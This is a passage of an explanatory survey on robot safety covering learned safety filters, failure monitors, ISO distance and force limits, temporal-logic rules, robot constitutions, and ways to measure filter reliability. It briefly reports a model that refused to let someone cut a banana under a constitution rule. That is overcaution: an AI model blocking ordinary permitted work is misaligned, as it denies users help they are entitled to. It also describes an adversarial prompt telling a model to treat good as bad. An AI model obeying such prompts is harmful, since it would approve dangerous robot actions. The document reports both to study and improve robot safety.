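The overlap is useful for comparing encoders, but it doesn't predict how many safe actions a real filter will refuse. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, which is why the first filter refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to 84–86% for the world model's encoder and 37% for the separate one.

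Unlike UNISafe's, this calibration bounds missed hazards, because the researchers set the threshold from recorded collisions. The bound covers only collisions like those in the recordings, which came from random pushes rather than from a planner. The separate encoder is similarly limited, because it is trained to keep whatever distinguished safe from dangerous actions in the labelled data. Training does not push it to keep information about a kind of obstacle that never caused a recorded collision.

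### Warning signs in the task policy

Some monitors don't need a world model because they look for signs of trouble in the task policy. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models. When these models fail at different tasks, their last-layer activations often fall in the same region. In one example, the robot worked normally until it dropped a pot, and the activations then moved into that region.

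The detector is a small network that takes these numbers as input and produces a failure score at every step, in less than a millisecond. It trains on successful and failed runs, each labelled only with its final result. The researchers tested it in four simulated settings, with some tasks left out of the training data. The table shows how often a failed run got a higher score than a successful one, averaged over the settings, where guessing would give 50%.

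| Signal | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's uncertainty about its own commands (two settings only) | 48–56% | 54–62% |
| Differences between ten sampled actions | 71% | 71% |
| Distance to stored numbers from earlier runs | 81% | 74% |
| *SAFE*, two versions | 81–82% | 77–78% |

The first row is another case of confident error. The policies' confidence in their commands was often about as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so using it to detect failure was hardly better than guessing. *SAFE* did clearly better on new tasks, but still ranked a failed run and a successful one in the wrong order more than one time in five. One version of it also did better than the other methods on a real arm, with 13 tasks and 60 runs of each.

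*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold by conformal calibration on successful runs of familiar tasks. Like UNISafe's calibration, this limits the rate of false alarms on familiar data but not the rate of missed failures. The detector also learns to recognise task failure rather than harm. When it raises an alarm, it can only stop the robot or call a person, because it has no safety policy to suggest another action.

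*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, a system that, unlike *SAFE*, does not need failed runs to learn from. It combines a check for several unfamiliar observations in a row with a measure of how uncertain the policy is about which action to take. Using both makes sense because an unfamiliar scene is often harmless. A new tablecloth, for example, may look unfamiliar without making the bag harder to lift. The researchers report that FIPER predicts failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods, but they have tested it only on policies that each do a single task.

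FIPER would struggle to detect the hazard if the policy that learned to lift sealed bags of sweets were given an open one. An open bag lying on the table can look almost the same as a sealed one, so the observations would resemble the training data. The demonstrations all showed the same lift by the closed end, so there would be little uncertainty in the policy's actions. FIPER's signals for unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions would probably both stay low until the sweets fell out. To prevent the spill, the robot would need recordings of open bags with the spills labelled, or a person to tell it in advance not to pull on the closed end.

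## Hand-written safety rules and how learned knowledge compares

A person can tell a robot in advance not to spill the sweets in several ways. One is a numerical limit, such as 5 cm a second on how fast the closed end of the bag may rise. Another is a formula about the order of events, which a program checks while the robot moves. The most familiar is a sentence, such as "Never lift an open bag by its closed end." These forms differ in what the robot has to sense and how much it has to interpret.

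### Limits on distance, speed and force

Factories mostly rely on numerical safety limits. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its current edition, from 2025, includes much of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share their workspace with people. Engineers can either keep the robot far enough away that it always stops before it touches anyone, or allow contact and limit how hard it may be.

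For the first strategy, ISO/TS 15066 adds up everything that shrinks the gap between person and robot before the robot stands still:

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person, $T_r$ is the time the system needs to react, and $T_s$ is the time the robot then needs to stop. $B$ is the distance the robot covers while braking. $C$ is how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions.

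Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, which is the speed the specification assumes when nothing measures it. The arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. The intrusion distance $C$ is 0.2 metres and the sensing allowance $Z$ is 0.1 metres. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres in that time, and the arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake, so the required distance is

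$$0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.19 \text{ m}$$

More than half of this distance comes from the person's walking, but a slower arm still needs much less room because it stops sooner. At 0.25 m/s with the same braking force, it needs only 0.61 metres.

The calculation requires a sensor that detects the person and a stopping time that is still accurate when the arm carries its heaviest load. It doesn't depend on what the robot is doing or how it learned to do it, so the answer is the same whether a simple program or a neural network that nobody understands controls the robot.

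For the second strategy, ISO/TS 15066 lists how much force and pressure each part of the body may receive. A robot may clamp a hand with at most 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and may hit it briefly with twice that if the hand is free to move away. To turn a force limit $F$ into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a spring with stiffness $k$:

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_h} + \frac{1}{m_r}$$

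Here $m_h$ is the mass of the body part and $m_r$ is the mass of the robot's moving parts. A hand counts as 0.6 kg with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. A robot arm with 10 kg of moving parts may hit a free hand at up to 1.36 m/s. A chest is softer but far heavier, and the same 280-newton force limit allows only 0.63 m/s. A small or narrow contact area can require a lower speed, because the pressure limit then becomes stricter than the force limit.

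These numbers are also based on data. The pressure limits come from tests in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure on their skin began to hurt, so they don't establish what is safe for children. They also apply only to blunt contact, and a robot holding a knife can cut someone with a force far below 140 newtons.

ISO 10218 does not cover homes. ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots, and *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it deals with hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property. ISO published the first edition in 2014 and has been revising it. Walking robots need different rules because cutting the power, which stops a factory arm, can make a walking robot fall on someone. ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for industrial robots that have to balance, was still a draft in 2025.

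### A rule about what has to happen first

"An open jar must not be lifted" is not a limit on any one quantity. Whether a lift is allowed depends on what happened before it. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, wrote rules of this kind for 200 simulated household tasks in a form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Their rule for jars is

$$\big(\text{on}(jar, table)\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{closed}(jar)\big) \wedge \mathbf{G}\ \text{intact}(jar)$$

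The sign $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until", so the jar has to stay on the table until it is closed. The "until" is weak because it does not require the robot to close the jar. With an ordinary "until", a robot that did nothing would break the rule. The sign $\wedge$ means "and", and $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", so the jar must also always remain intact, which the researchers define as upright and not dropped.

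Software converts the formula into a monitor that updates its verdict at every step. The table follows two runs.

| Step | Careful run | Verdict | Careless run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the table, open | No violation | On the table, open | No violation |
| 2 | On the table, closed | No violation | Lifted, open | Violation |
| 3 | Lifted, closed | No violation | On the table, closed | Violation |

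The careless run stays a violation even after the robot puts the jar back and closes it, because the contents could already have spilled.

Now suppose the robot closes the jar, opens it again and then lifts it. The formula allows this, because the first closing satisfies the "until" for the rest of the run. Peng and colleagues' own wording, that the jar must stay on the table until its hinge is closed, has the same gap. To forbid every lift of an open jar, the first part would have to be

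$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{closed}(jar) \vee \text{on}(jar, table)\big)$$

where $\vee$ means "or". A reader can find and fix a gap like this in minutes, before the robot moves. Finding the equivalent gap in a learned filter would take a test that happens to include a reopened jar.

Someone also has to define every word in the formula. A jar counts as upright if it tilts by less than 30 degrees, but the limit for a container of liquid is 15 degrees. A spill means losing more than 15% of the contents, so a robot could lose nine sweets from a bag of 60 without breaking the rule, whereas Nakamura and colleagues counted the loss of a single Skittle as a spill.

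### Whether robots obey rules they are given

Peng and colleagues used their monitors to test vision-language-action models. They trained four of them on 8,000 demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a rule. The trained models still broke a rule in 6–21% of the runs in which they completed the task. Models without this training appeared safe in about 80% of runs, but in half to four-fifths of those runs, the robot never touched a relevant object.

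The instructions in these runs did not mention the safety rule. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained more copies of three models with the rule added to the instruction, either in words or as a formula. One group of tasks involved closing and carrying a jar, and the other involved taking an object out of a stack without toppling anything. The table shows how often the robot broke no rule, counting only runs in which it touched a relevant object.

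| | Jar: no rule given | Rule in words | Rule as formula | Stack: no rule given | Rule in words | Rule as formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 61.0% | **73.5%** | 69.2% | **69.7%** | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51.4% | **64.0%** | 56.6% | 38.3% | 31.3% | **40.5%** |
| SmolVLA | 30.3% | **41.6%** | 33.3% | 22.2% | **24.6%** | 19.2% |

With the jar, both forms of the rule helped every model, and words helped more. With the stack, neither form helped consistently, and π0.5 did worse with either one. Each figure comes from at most about 80 runs, so a 12-point difference for a single model could be due to chance. The improvement across all three models with the jar is less likely to be.

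The experiment does not show that the models understood the rule. Each copy trained on one group of tasks, in which every demonstration came with the same kind of rule and the robot always followed it. A better test would give a trained model a rule it had never seen, or remove the rule for a jar that was safe to lift open, and check whether the model's behaviour changed. Even in the best result, the robot broke the rule in more than a quarter of the runs, which is far too often for a household robot. A rule in an instruction only influences the policy, so enforcing it requires something else to stop the robot when it is about to break the rule.

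The monitors in *ManiGuard* could in principle do that, but in the tests they only observed. They also read the position of every object directly from the simulator. When the researchers repeated some tasks on a real arm, a person had to judge whether a violation had occurred. Across twelve matched settings, success rates in simulation and reality were strongly correlated (0.91), but violation rates were barely correlated (0.09).

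### Rules written as sentences

Many household hazards are easier to describe in ordinary language than in exact numbers and formulas, and a vision-language model can read such descriptions. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call a list of such descriptions a robot constitution. They put the whole list at the start of the model's prompt and ask the model whether a proposed instruction would violate it.

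People can write a constitution by hand, but the researchers generated most of theirs. They began with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene and a rule against the bad ones. One rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A program merged thousands of these rules into shorter lists, leaving out rules that repeated or contradicted others.

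To compare constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark, named after the science-fiction writer whose Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known example of one. Some of its questions use the altered photographs. Others come from a US database of injuries treated in hospital emergency departments, with 338,265 cases from 2023 alone. One question describes a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway and is about to leave it without a warning sign. The injury reports are a good source for hazards that robots cannot learn about through interaction, such as burns and poisoning, because the accidents have already happened to people. A model's *alignment* is the share of its verdicts that match the human ones.

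#### What amending the rules achieved

A rule that sounds sensible can still give a bad answer. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being, so a robot surgeon following it could refuse to make the first cut in a life-saving operation. The researchers automated the search for such cases with a language model, which generates a situation where a rule gives the wrong answer, writes an amendment to handle it, and repeats the process several times.

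For one generated constitution of 32 rules, five rounds of amendment raised alignment from 68.7% to 80.6%. Each figure is the average of a normal test, in which the model just answers the questions, and an adversarial test, which imitates a robot whose underlying model has gone wrong. The adversarial prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly.

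| | Normal test | Adversarial test | Average | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% | 0 |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% | 2,990 |
| The same rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% | 33,776 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% | 370 |
| The Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% | 1,101 |

In the normal test, the 32 rules did worse than no constitution, and the amended version did only three points better. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model without a constitution, which had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. The constitutions made a much bigger difference in the adversarial test, so they seem more useful for protecting against a badly behaved model than for advising a good one.

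Amending the rules also does not always improve them. It made Asimov's laws worse on both tests. It made the generated rules eleven times longer, and the constitution with the highest average, 84.3%, has about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel. Written rules are useful mainly because a person can read and check them, and that advantage is largely lost at this length.

In a live demonstration, a model with a constitution refused to let someone cut a banana because one of its rules protects fragile items. The model cited the rule it had applied and a person could correct it, which is a strength of written rules. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a constitution works only together with common sense about what each rule is for.

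The benchmark tests judgements about text and images, not whether a robot can move safely. All the figures in the table come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of how current models would do. Google DeepMind released an upgraded version of the benchmark in September 2025.

### Comparing rules with learned knowledge

Very few experiments have directly compared written rules with learned hazard knowledge on the same robot and task. The closest is Shan and colleagues' simulation, in which a hand-written collision check was probably better at preventing contacts, but the learned monitor prevented far more falls. Kahn and colleagues' off-road test gave similar evidence, as the lidar robot sometimes stopped in grass it could have driven through.

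Both results make sense, because a rule works well when the harm follows from something simple the robot can measure, such as the distance between two solid objects. Learning works better when the harm depends on how things behave when the robot touches them. But the evidence is limited, and the collision check relied on exact measurements that no real robot has. The table is therefore based partly on reasoning about how the two methods work.

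| | Written rules | Learned hazard knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Those that someone foresaw and could describe | Those that the recordings contain and someone or something labelled |
| Dependence on perception | The robot must recognise every term in the rule | The latent state must keep the details that matter |
| Unfamiliar situations | The rule still applies, but the danger may lie outside it | Predictions can be wrong without any warning |
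| Ease of inspection | People can read a short rule | People can test the model but not read it |
| Cost of a change | Editing a line, then testing again | Usually new labels and new training |
| Assurance | Proof, if the inputs and the robot's stopping behaviour are correct | Error rates for situations like those tested |

#### The case for rules

Written rules can cover harm that nobody is willing to record as training data. The warning about mixing bleach, for example, protects people from the robot's first day of use. Rules can also hold in untested situations. The separation distance of 1.19 metres applies even to a new visitor in an unfamiliar room.

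This protection lasts only as long as the robot correctly senses the things the rule refers to. Tsai and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. A rule that keeps the arm away from the pitcher would not help, because the arm can pull the pitcher off the table by the cord without touching it. They also cite a real case, in which a four-legged robot worked out rules for its surroundings from camera images and a controller enforced the resulting boundaries. In 30 trials, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting a boundary in the wrong place, not from the controller failing to enforce a correct boundary.

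Some safety rules contain terms that a robot can't check by sensing when it needs to apply the rule. Suppose a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, is interrupted while rinsing it, and is later asked to wipe a light-coloured chair. The rule "use only clean cloths" is correct, but a folded dark cloth looks the same with or without paint on it. A task record that lists the cloth as cleaned shows only that the robot started to clean it. Tsai and colleagues argue that the restriction on using that cloth should stay in force until the robot has fresh evidence about it.

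#### The case for learning

For some hazards, such as a robot spilling sweets from an open bag, nobody knows how to write the rule. Banning the robot from touching the closed end of the bag would be too broad, and a more precise rule would have to refer to sweets that the robot cannot see. A learned filter only has to find some visible pattern that comes before a spill.

However, a latent safety filter finds such patterns only where it has data, as the failures with M&M's bags showed. The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 also depend on data, but anyone can look up that the volunteers were healthy adults and conclude that the limits may not protect a child. Users of a latent safety filter have no comparable record of which bags it covers.

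Hand-written rules are not always easier to change than learned knowledge. Editing a sentence in a constitution takes seconds, but Peng and colleagues' results with the stack suggest that the edit may not affect a policy's behavior. A changed separation distance takes effect immediately because a controller enforces it. *AnySafe* lets users change a learned filter's constraint without retraining the filter.

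Since each approach is weak where the other is fairly strong, several research groups have combined them.

### Mining rules from recordings

One way to combine the two approaches is to learn a rule from data but write it in a form that people can read. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, did this with recordings of cars in traffic and of robots that people steered along pavements. The recordings show only acceptable behaviour, so the researchers made altered copies in which, for example, a car speeds or a robot crowds the people in front of it. Each alteration specifies which direction is worse, such as faster driving, but not how fast is too fast.

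A search program guided by a language model then proposes formulas $\Phi$ and looks for the one with the highest score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[\rho] \;-\; \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{altered}}[\max(0, \rho)] \;-\; \lambda_2\,\text{complexity}(\Phi)$$

The *robustness* $\rho$ is the margin by which a recording satisfies the formula. If the formula requires a clearance of at least 0.48 metres and the robot never came closer than 0.60 metres, $\rho$ is 0.12. A formula scores well if the original recordings satisfy it by a wide margin, the altered ones do not, and it is short. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the two penalties count.

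The pavement recordings produced 17 conditions that must always hold, with thresholds that nobody set by hand. One is the clearance of 0.48 metres. Another requires 0.6 metres unless at least three people are nearby, which reflects how people accept less space in a crowd. When the researchers varied the size of the alterations by a factor of 16, the thresholds typically moved by less than 1%.

The mined rules then served as a *shield*, which works like a safety filter. It predicts the next five steps for each action the policy could take. If the policy's choice would break a rule while a person or vehicle is close, the shield replaces it with the action that leaves the largest margin. In a driving simulator, the shield reduced collisions from 14 to 4 and total infractions from 20 to 7, and slightly raised the overall driving score. The researchers also tested it on two policies that steer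 a robot among simulated people, with 1,839 episodes each. The share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one policy and from 30.1% to 5.2% for the other, while the robots reached their goals about as often as before.

These simulators and policies were new to the shield, so the result is good evidence that a mined rule can carry over to a new system. But the rule is far from complete. It flagged only 51.8% of 1,696 recorded simulated contacts with people, and it raised an alarm in 22% of the recordings without a contact. The shield may do better in use because it checks every step and can therefore act at several points before a collision.

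Mining rules also requires foresight, because a mined rule covers only the kinds of bad behaviour that someone, or a language model, thought to imitate. When the researchers left out every altered recording about crowd density, the search kept only 4% of the ability those recordings had given it to detect such problems.

The evidence from real robots is weaker still. Nukapotula and colleagues ran their planning system on a wheeled robot in an office, where it stopped or replanned whenever someone came within a metre. That distance was fixed, and the mined rule played no part in triggering the response. The mined rule was active in five simulated missions through a crowded factory, four of which ended without a collision. In the fifth, the crowd was so dense that the robot couldn't find a new plan permitted by the rule in time.

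### Choosing which rules apply

Long constitutions are hard to read and slow to process, and most of their rules are irrelevant to any given task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, keep a library of 93 written rules and train a small model to choose the ones that apply. An ordinary text search can return rules that resemble the task but don't apply to the scene. For "pour a glass of water", it might find a rule about keeping liquids away from electronics, which matters only if there is a laptop on the table.

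A vision-language model therefore first describes the scene in words. The selection model turns each rule into a point $x_i$, and turns the task and scene together into a dividing plane with direction $w$ and offset $b$. A rule applies if its point lies on the positive side of the plane:

$$d_i = \frac{w \cdot x_i + b}{\lVert w \rVert} > 0$$

The real points have 512 coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the task is to pour water beside a laptop, and the model produces $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$. If the rule about liquids and electronics is at (3, 1), its value is (9 + 4 − 5)/5 = 1.6, so the planner receives that rule. If a rule about pointing knives away from people is at (0, 1), its value is (0 + 4 − 5)/5 = −0.2, so the planner does not receive it. Without the laptop, the rules would have the same coordinates, but the model would produce a different plane.

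The researchers trained the model on 50 scenes and tested it on 150 tasks in 50 new scenes. People had marked which rules applied to each task. For a fair comparison, the text search had to return the same number of rules as the model.

| | Applicable rules found | Selected rules that applied | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 24.3% | 26.1% | 0 of 150 |
| Learned selection | 37.5% | 40.2% | 4 of 150 |

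Learned selection is clearly better than text search, but it still missed more than 60% of the rules that applied, and even a well-written rule has no effect if the robot doesn't look it up.

A second model, the Safety Inspector, is meant to catch these omissions. It examines the finished plan, adds missing rules, removes irrelevant ones and sends the corrected list back to the planner. After three failed inspections, the robot calls a person. The best version decided correctly whether to pass a plan in 97.7% of 390 cases from 30 new scenes. It was less accurate at making corrections, which fully matched the expected ones in 67% of the cases where it rightly rejected a plan.

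Wu and colleagues also let the system learn from its corrections while it worked through 50 scenes. The table shows how many plans in each batch of ten both passed the inspection and proved safe and complete on human review.

| Scenes already processed | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and complete plans, out of 10 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Batches of ten are too small to show a trend. The two demonstrations on a real robot are easier to interpret. In one, the robot moved a pair of scissors out of the way before putting a roll of tape on a shelf. Wu and colleagues state that their system does not replace collision avoidance, safety control of the robot's motion or formal verification. The system chooses what the robot should do, but not how fast it moves or how hard it presses.

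### A learned planner inside fixed limits

Fixed limits can fill that gap. In this design, learned parts choose the actions and a separate, much simpler controller enforces limits on speed, force and distance. The limits still apply when the learned parts make a mistake, but only if those parts cannot bypass the controller, a condition that Tsai and colleagues also set. Safety standards also restrict how often such a controller may fail per hour.

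The separation formula gives the arm with the bag of sweets a top speed for every distance to the nearest person. The table uses the same reaction time, braking force and allowances as before.

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1.19 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.90 m | 0.65 m/s |
| 0.61 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.46 m or less | 0 |

Within these limits, the task policy can lift the bag however it has learned to, and a latent safety filter can reject lifts that would spill the sweets. The speed limit keeps the arm from hitting someone but allows a violent pull on the bag when nobody is near. The filter can prevent that pull, but it can protect people only if its training data included them.

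The layers can also interfere with each other. Tsai and colleagues point out that a stop can become unsafe, for example when a robot is carrying a filled container. If someone steps close while the arm is swinging an open bag of sweets, the controller brakes hard and the sweets may fly out. If the robot is carrying a cup of hot tea, the stop could scald the person it was meant to protect.

A filter trained without the speed limit may treat a situation as safe because the arm could rescue it with a quick movement, but the controller would block that movement. If engineers include the same limits and sudden stops in the simulated training, the filter can learn to slow the bag down before anyone comes that close.

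## Measuring whether learned hazard knowledge is reliable

A learned safety filter's accuracy isn't enough to show that a robot arm can recognize hazards reliably. If a company reports 92% accuracy, a buyer still can't tell how many spills the filter will miss, how often it will stop the arm unnecessarily, or whether anyone has tested it outside a laboratory.

### Five measures and how each can mislead

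| Measure | Definition | How a poor filter can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of hazardous actions that the filter lets through | It rejects nearly everything |
| False alarm rate | Share of safe actions that it rejects | It rejects nearly nothing |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of hazardous actions caught and the share of safe actions accepted | It makes few errors of one kind and many of the other |
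| Intervention rate | Share of all actions that it replaces | It intervenes rarely, but at the wrong moments |
| Unfinished tasks | Share of runs that end with neither success nor harm | It lets the robot finish by taking risks |

A low miss rate can be misleading if a model predicts failure for almost everything. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a world model could tell actions that would fail at a task from actions that would succeed. On one set of simulated tasks, the model missed only 2.5% of the failing actions, rating them as likely to succeed, but it also rated 99.4% of the successful actions as failures. Its balanced accuracy was 49%, about the same as guessing.

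Balanced accuracy shows that problem, but it doesn't show how the errors divide between missed hazards and rejected safe actions. Shan and colleagues tested several monitors on 1,352 new examples. The hand-written collision check scored 72% and the small network without images scored 74%, but the collision check missed 52% of the hazards and rejected 4% of the safe actions, while the network missed 30% and rejected 21%. A buyer might prefer the network for a robot that carries hot tea and the collision check for one that sorts plastic cups, where a missed hazard would probably do less harm.

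Improving hazard detection can also make a robot worse at its job. *World Models Dream of Success* describes retraining, in another simulator, a model that both predicts outcomes and chooses the robot's actions. The model became slightly better at telling failures from successes, but the robot then opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting violations, task performance and the share of rejected plans together. A guarantee from conformal calibration can't replace these measurements because it bounds only one error rate, such as false alarms on familiar data.

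### How common the hazards are

Shan and colleagues' Safe-Guard had a balanced accuracy of 92.1% on the new examples. For this example, we can assume that it is right 92.1% of the time on both hazardous and safe actions. The version they examined most closely came near this, catching 92.5% of hazards and accepting 91.9% of safe actions.

If $p$ is the share of actions that are hazardous, $r$ the share of hazards caught and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

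$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 actions. In the first row, 29% of them are hazardous, as in Shan and colleagues' dataset.

| Hazardous actions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 (29%) | 2,671 | 229 | 561 | 83% |
| 100 (1%) | 92 | 8 | 782 | 11% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 1 | 789 | 1% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. Alarms become less trustworthy only because there are far more safe actions that can trigger false alarms. If 1% of actions are hazardous, the false alarm rate has to fall from 7.9% to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real.

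Whether this matters depends on what the robot does after an alarm. A robot that checks one action chunk a second would raise about 280 false alarms an hour at this rate, or one every 13 seconds. The owner will soon switch the filter off if every alarm calls a person, but may put up with it if the robot only retreats slightly, although this will make the robot slow.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic about Safe-Guard. On the real arm, Safe-Guard raised only three false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles, and each run contains many chunks. Many of the safe examples in the dataset are near misses, which are harder to judge than ordinary movements. The false alarm rate depends on which safe actions are in the test, so a buyer should ask for the rate in normal work.

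### How many trials are enough

With Safe-Guard, 6 of the 60 staged runs on the real arm still had a hazard. This suggests a rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, is roughly 4% to 21%. The drop from 43 hazardous runs to 6 is far too large to be chance. The ContactGuard-style monitor left 11 hazardous runs, and the difference between it and Safe-Guard could well be chance, because its interval of about 10% to 30% overlaps Safe-Guard's.

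A test without any accidents also leaves room for doubt. If each run has a probability $p$ of causing harm, the probability of $n$ harmless runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 60 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. After 300, it could be 1%.

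The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show by testing alone that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company needs about three million hours without one. That would take 342 years with one arm running day and night, or about four months with a thousand arms. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Even then, the result holds only for the conditions and the system tested. If the company retrains the filter after two million hours, those hours are evidence about the old filter. They may still be informative about the new one if the change was small, but the simple calculation no longer applies.

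### What an industrial safety rating covers

Manufacturers of factory equipment do claim failure rates this low. ISO 13849-1 (*Safety of machinery*, 2023) defines five performance levels for *safety functions*, such as stopping an arm when someone opens a gate. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The ranges below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, converted to failures per million hours. The last column shows how many failure-free hours would be needed to demonstrate the upper end of each range by testing alone.

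| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 30,000 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 300,000 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 million |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 3 million |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 million |

Hyundai Robotics' *Safety performance*, part of a robot manual, lists one of the company's collaborative robots at level d. Engineers calculate such a rating from the reliability of the components, the share of faults the system detects and whether a second channel can take over, so they don't need to run a robot for three million hours to support it. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes adding up the failure rates of the subsystems as the preferred method. If a sensor fails dangerously 0.1 times per million hours, the control logic 0.05 times and the brake 0.2 times, the total is 0.35, which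 falls within level d.

This works because engineers know fairly well how relays and brakes wear out, but it doesn't cover errors of judgement. If a relay sticks and the arm keeps moving after a stop command, the safety function has failed. But a learned filter can wrongly calculate that a sharp pull on the bag is safe even when its hardware is faultless, and component failure rates don't predict that mistake.

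ISO 13849-1 deals separately with *systematic* failures, which come from mistakes in specifying, building or modifying a system. Failures caused by a badly trained filter arguably belong in this category, but DGUV notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. A buyer can therefore learn something about a robot's protective stop from "level d" on its data sheet, but not about its hazard knowledge.

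If a robot faces one hazardous action an hour and its filter misses 7.9% of them, the filter will miss 79,000 per million hours, while level d allows at most one dangerous failure in that time. The two figures count different things, and most missed hazards may injure nobody, but the gap shows why engineers put a simple controller with a rated stop underneath a learned filter rather than relying on the filter alone.

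### Why test results may not carry over

Shan and colleagues chose which hazards to stage on the real arm. In a kitchen, the robot may face a kind of hazard that nobody thought to stage.

The retraining experiments in *World Models Dream of Success* show that testing a world model only on the set of tasks it was trained on can greatly overstate its reliability on other tasks. The researchers altered successful demonstrations in one set of simulated tasks, checked which altered versions failed, and retrained a world model on the results. They measured how often a successful action got a higher score than a failing one, where guessing gives 50%. Retraining raised this from 50% to 74% on new examples from the same set, but the retrained model reached only 63%, 59% and 49% on three other sets of tasks in the same simulator.

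Recorded data also differ from live operation, where the robot's own choices determine which actions the filter judges. Safe-Guard caught 92.5% of the hazards in the new recorded examples, but 82.0% of the hazardous chunks that the task policy proposed in live simulation. The false alarm rate also fell, from 8.1% to 5.3%, so part of the drop in detection may come from a more permissive setting. Even so, the average of the accuracies on hazardous and safe examples dropped from about 92% to 88%.

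Better detection alone would not have prevented every accident. Shan and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector, which rejected exactly the hazardous chunks. In the varied scenes, hazards still occurred in 3 of 80 trials, compared with 22 without a filter and 8 with Safe-Guard. Presumably, the robot had sometimes reached a situation where its simple retreat could no longer prevent the hazard, and a detection score does not measure how often that happens.

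Moving from simulation to hardware adds further uncertainty. Peng and colleagues compared violation rates in the two for household tasks and found that they barely correlated. *World Models Dream of Success* reports more encouraging results from a real arm that moved a cup. A video model retrained only on successes predicted a success-like outcome for 27 of 30 failing actions, while a model also trained on failures did so for 10 of 30. The improvement is clear, but the test covered a single task, and the 95% interval for the second model's rate is about 17% to 53%.

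### Testing robots inside Veo

Real trials are slow, and some are too dangerous to run. An alternative is to let the robot's task policy act inside a world model, which generates camera images and updates them in response to the policy's actions. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025) describes a large test of this idea, checked against more than 1,600 real trials.

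The researchers adapted Veo 2, a video-generation model, using robot recordings. The adapted model takes the current view from four cameras and the robot's planned positions, then generates all four views together. The researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot, with five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

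Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. It is therefore much more useful for choosing the better of two policies than for estimating how often either will fail.

The researchers then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and recreated these scenes with real objects. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it is based on only a few kinds of change and could be high partly by luck.

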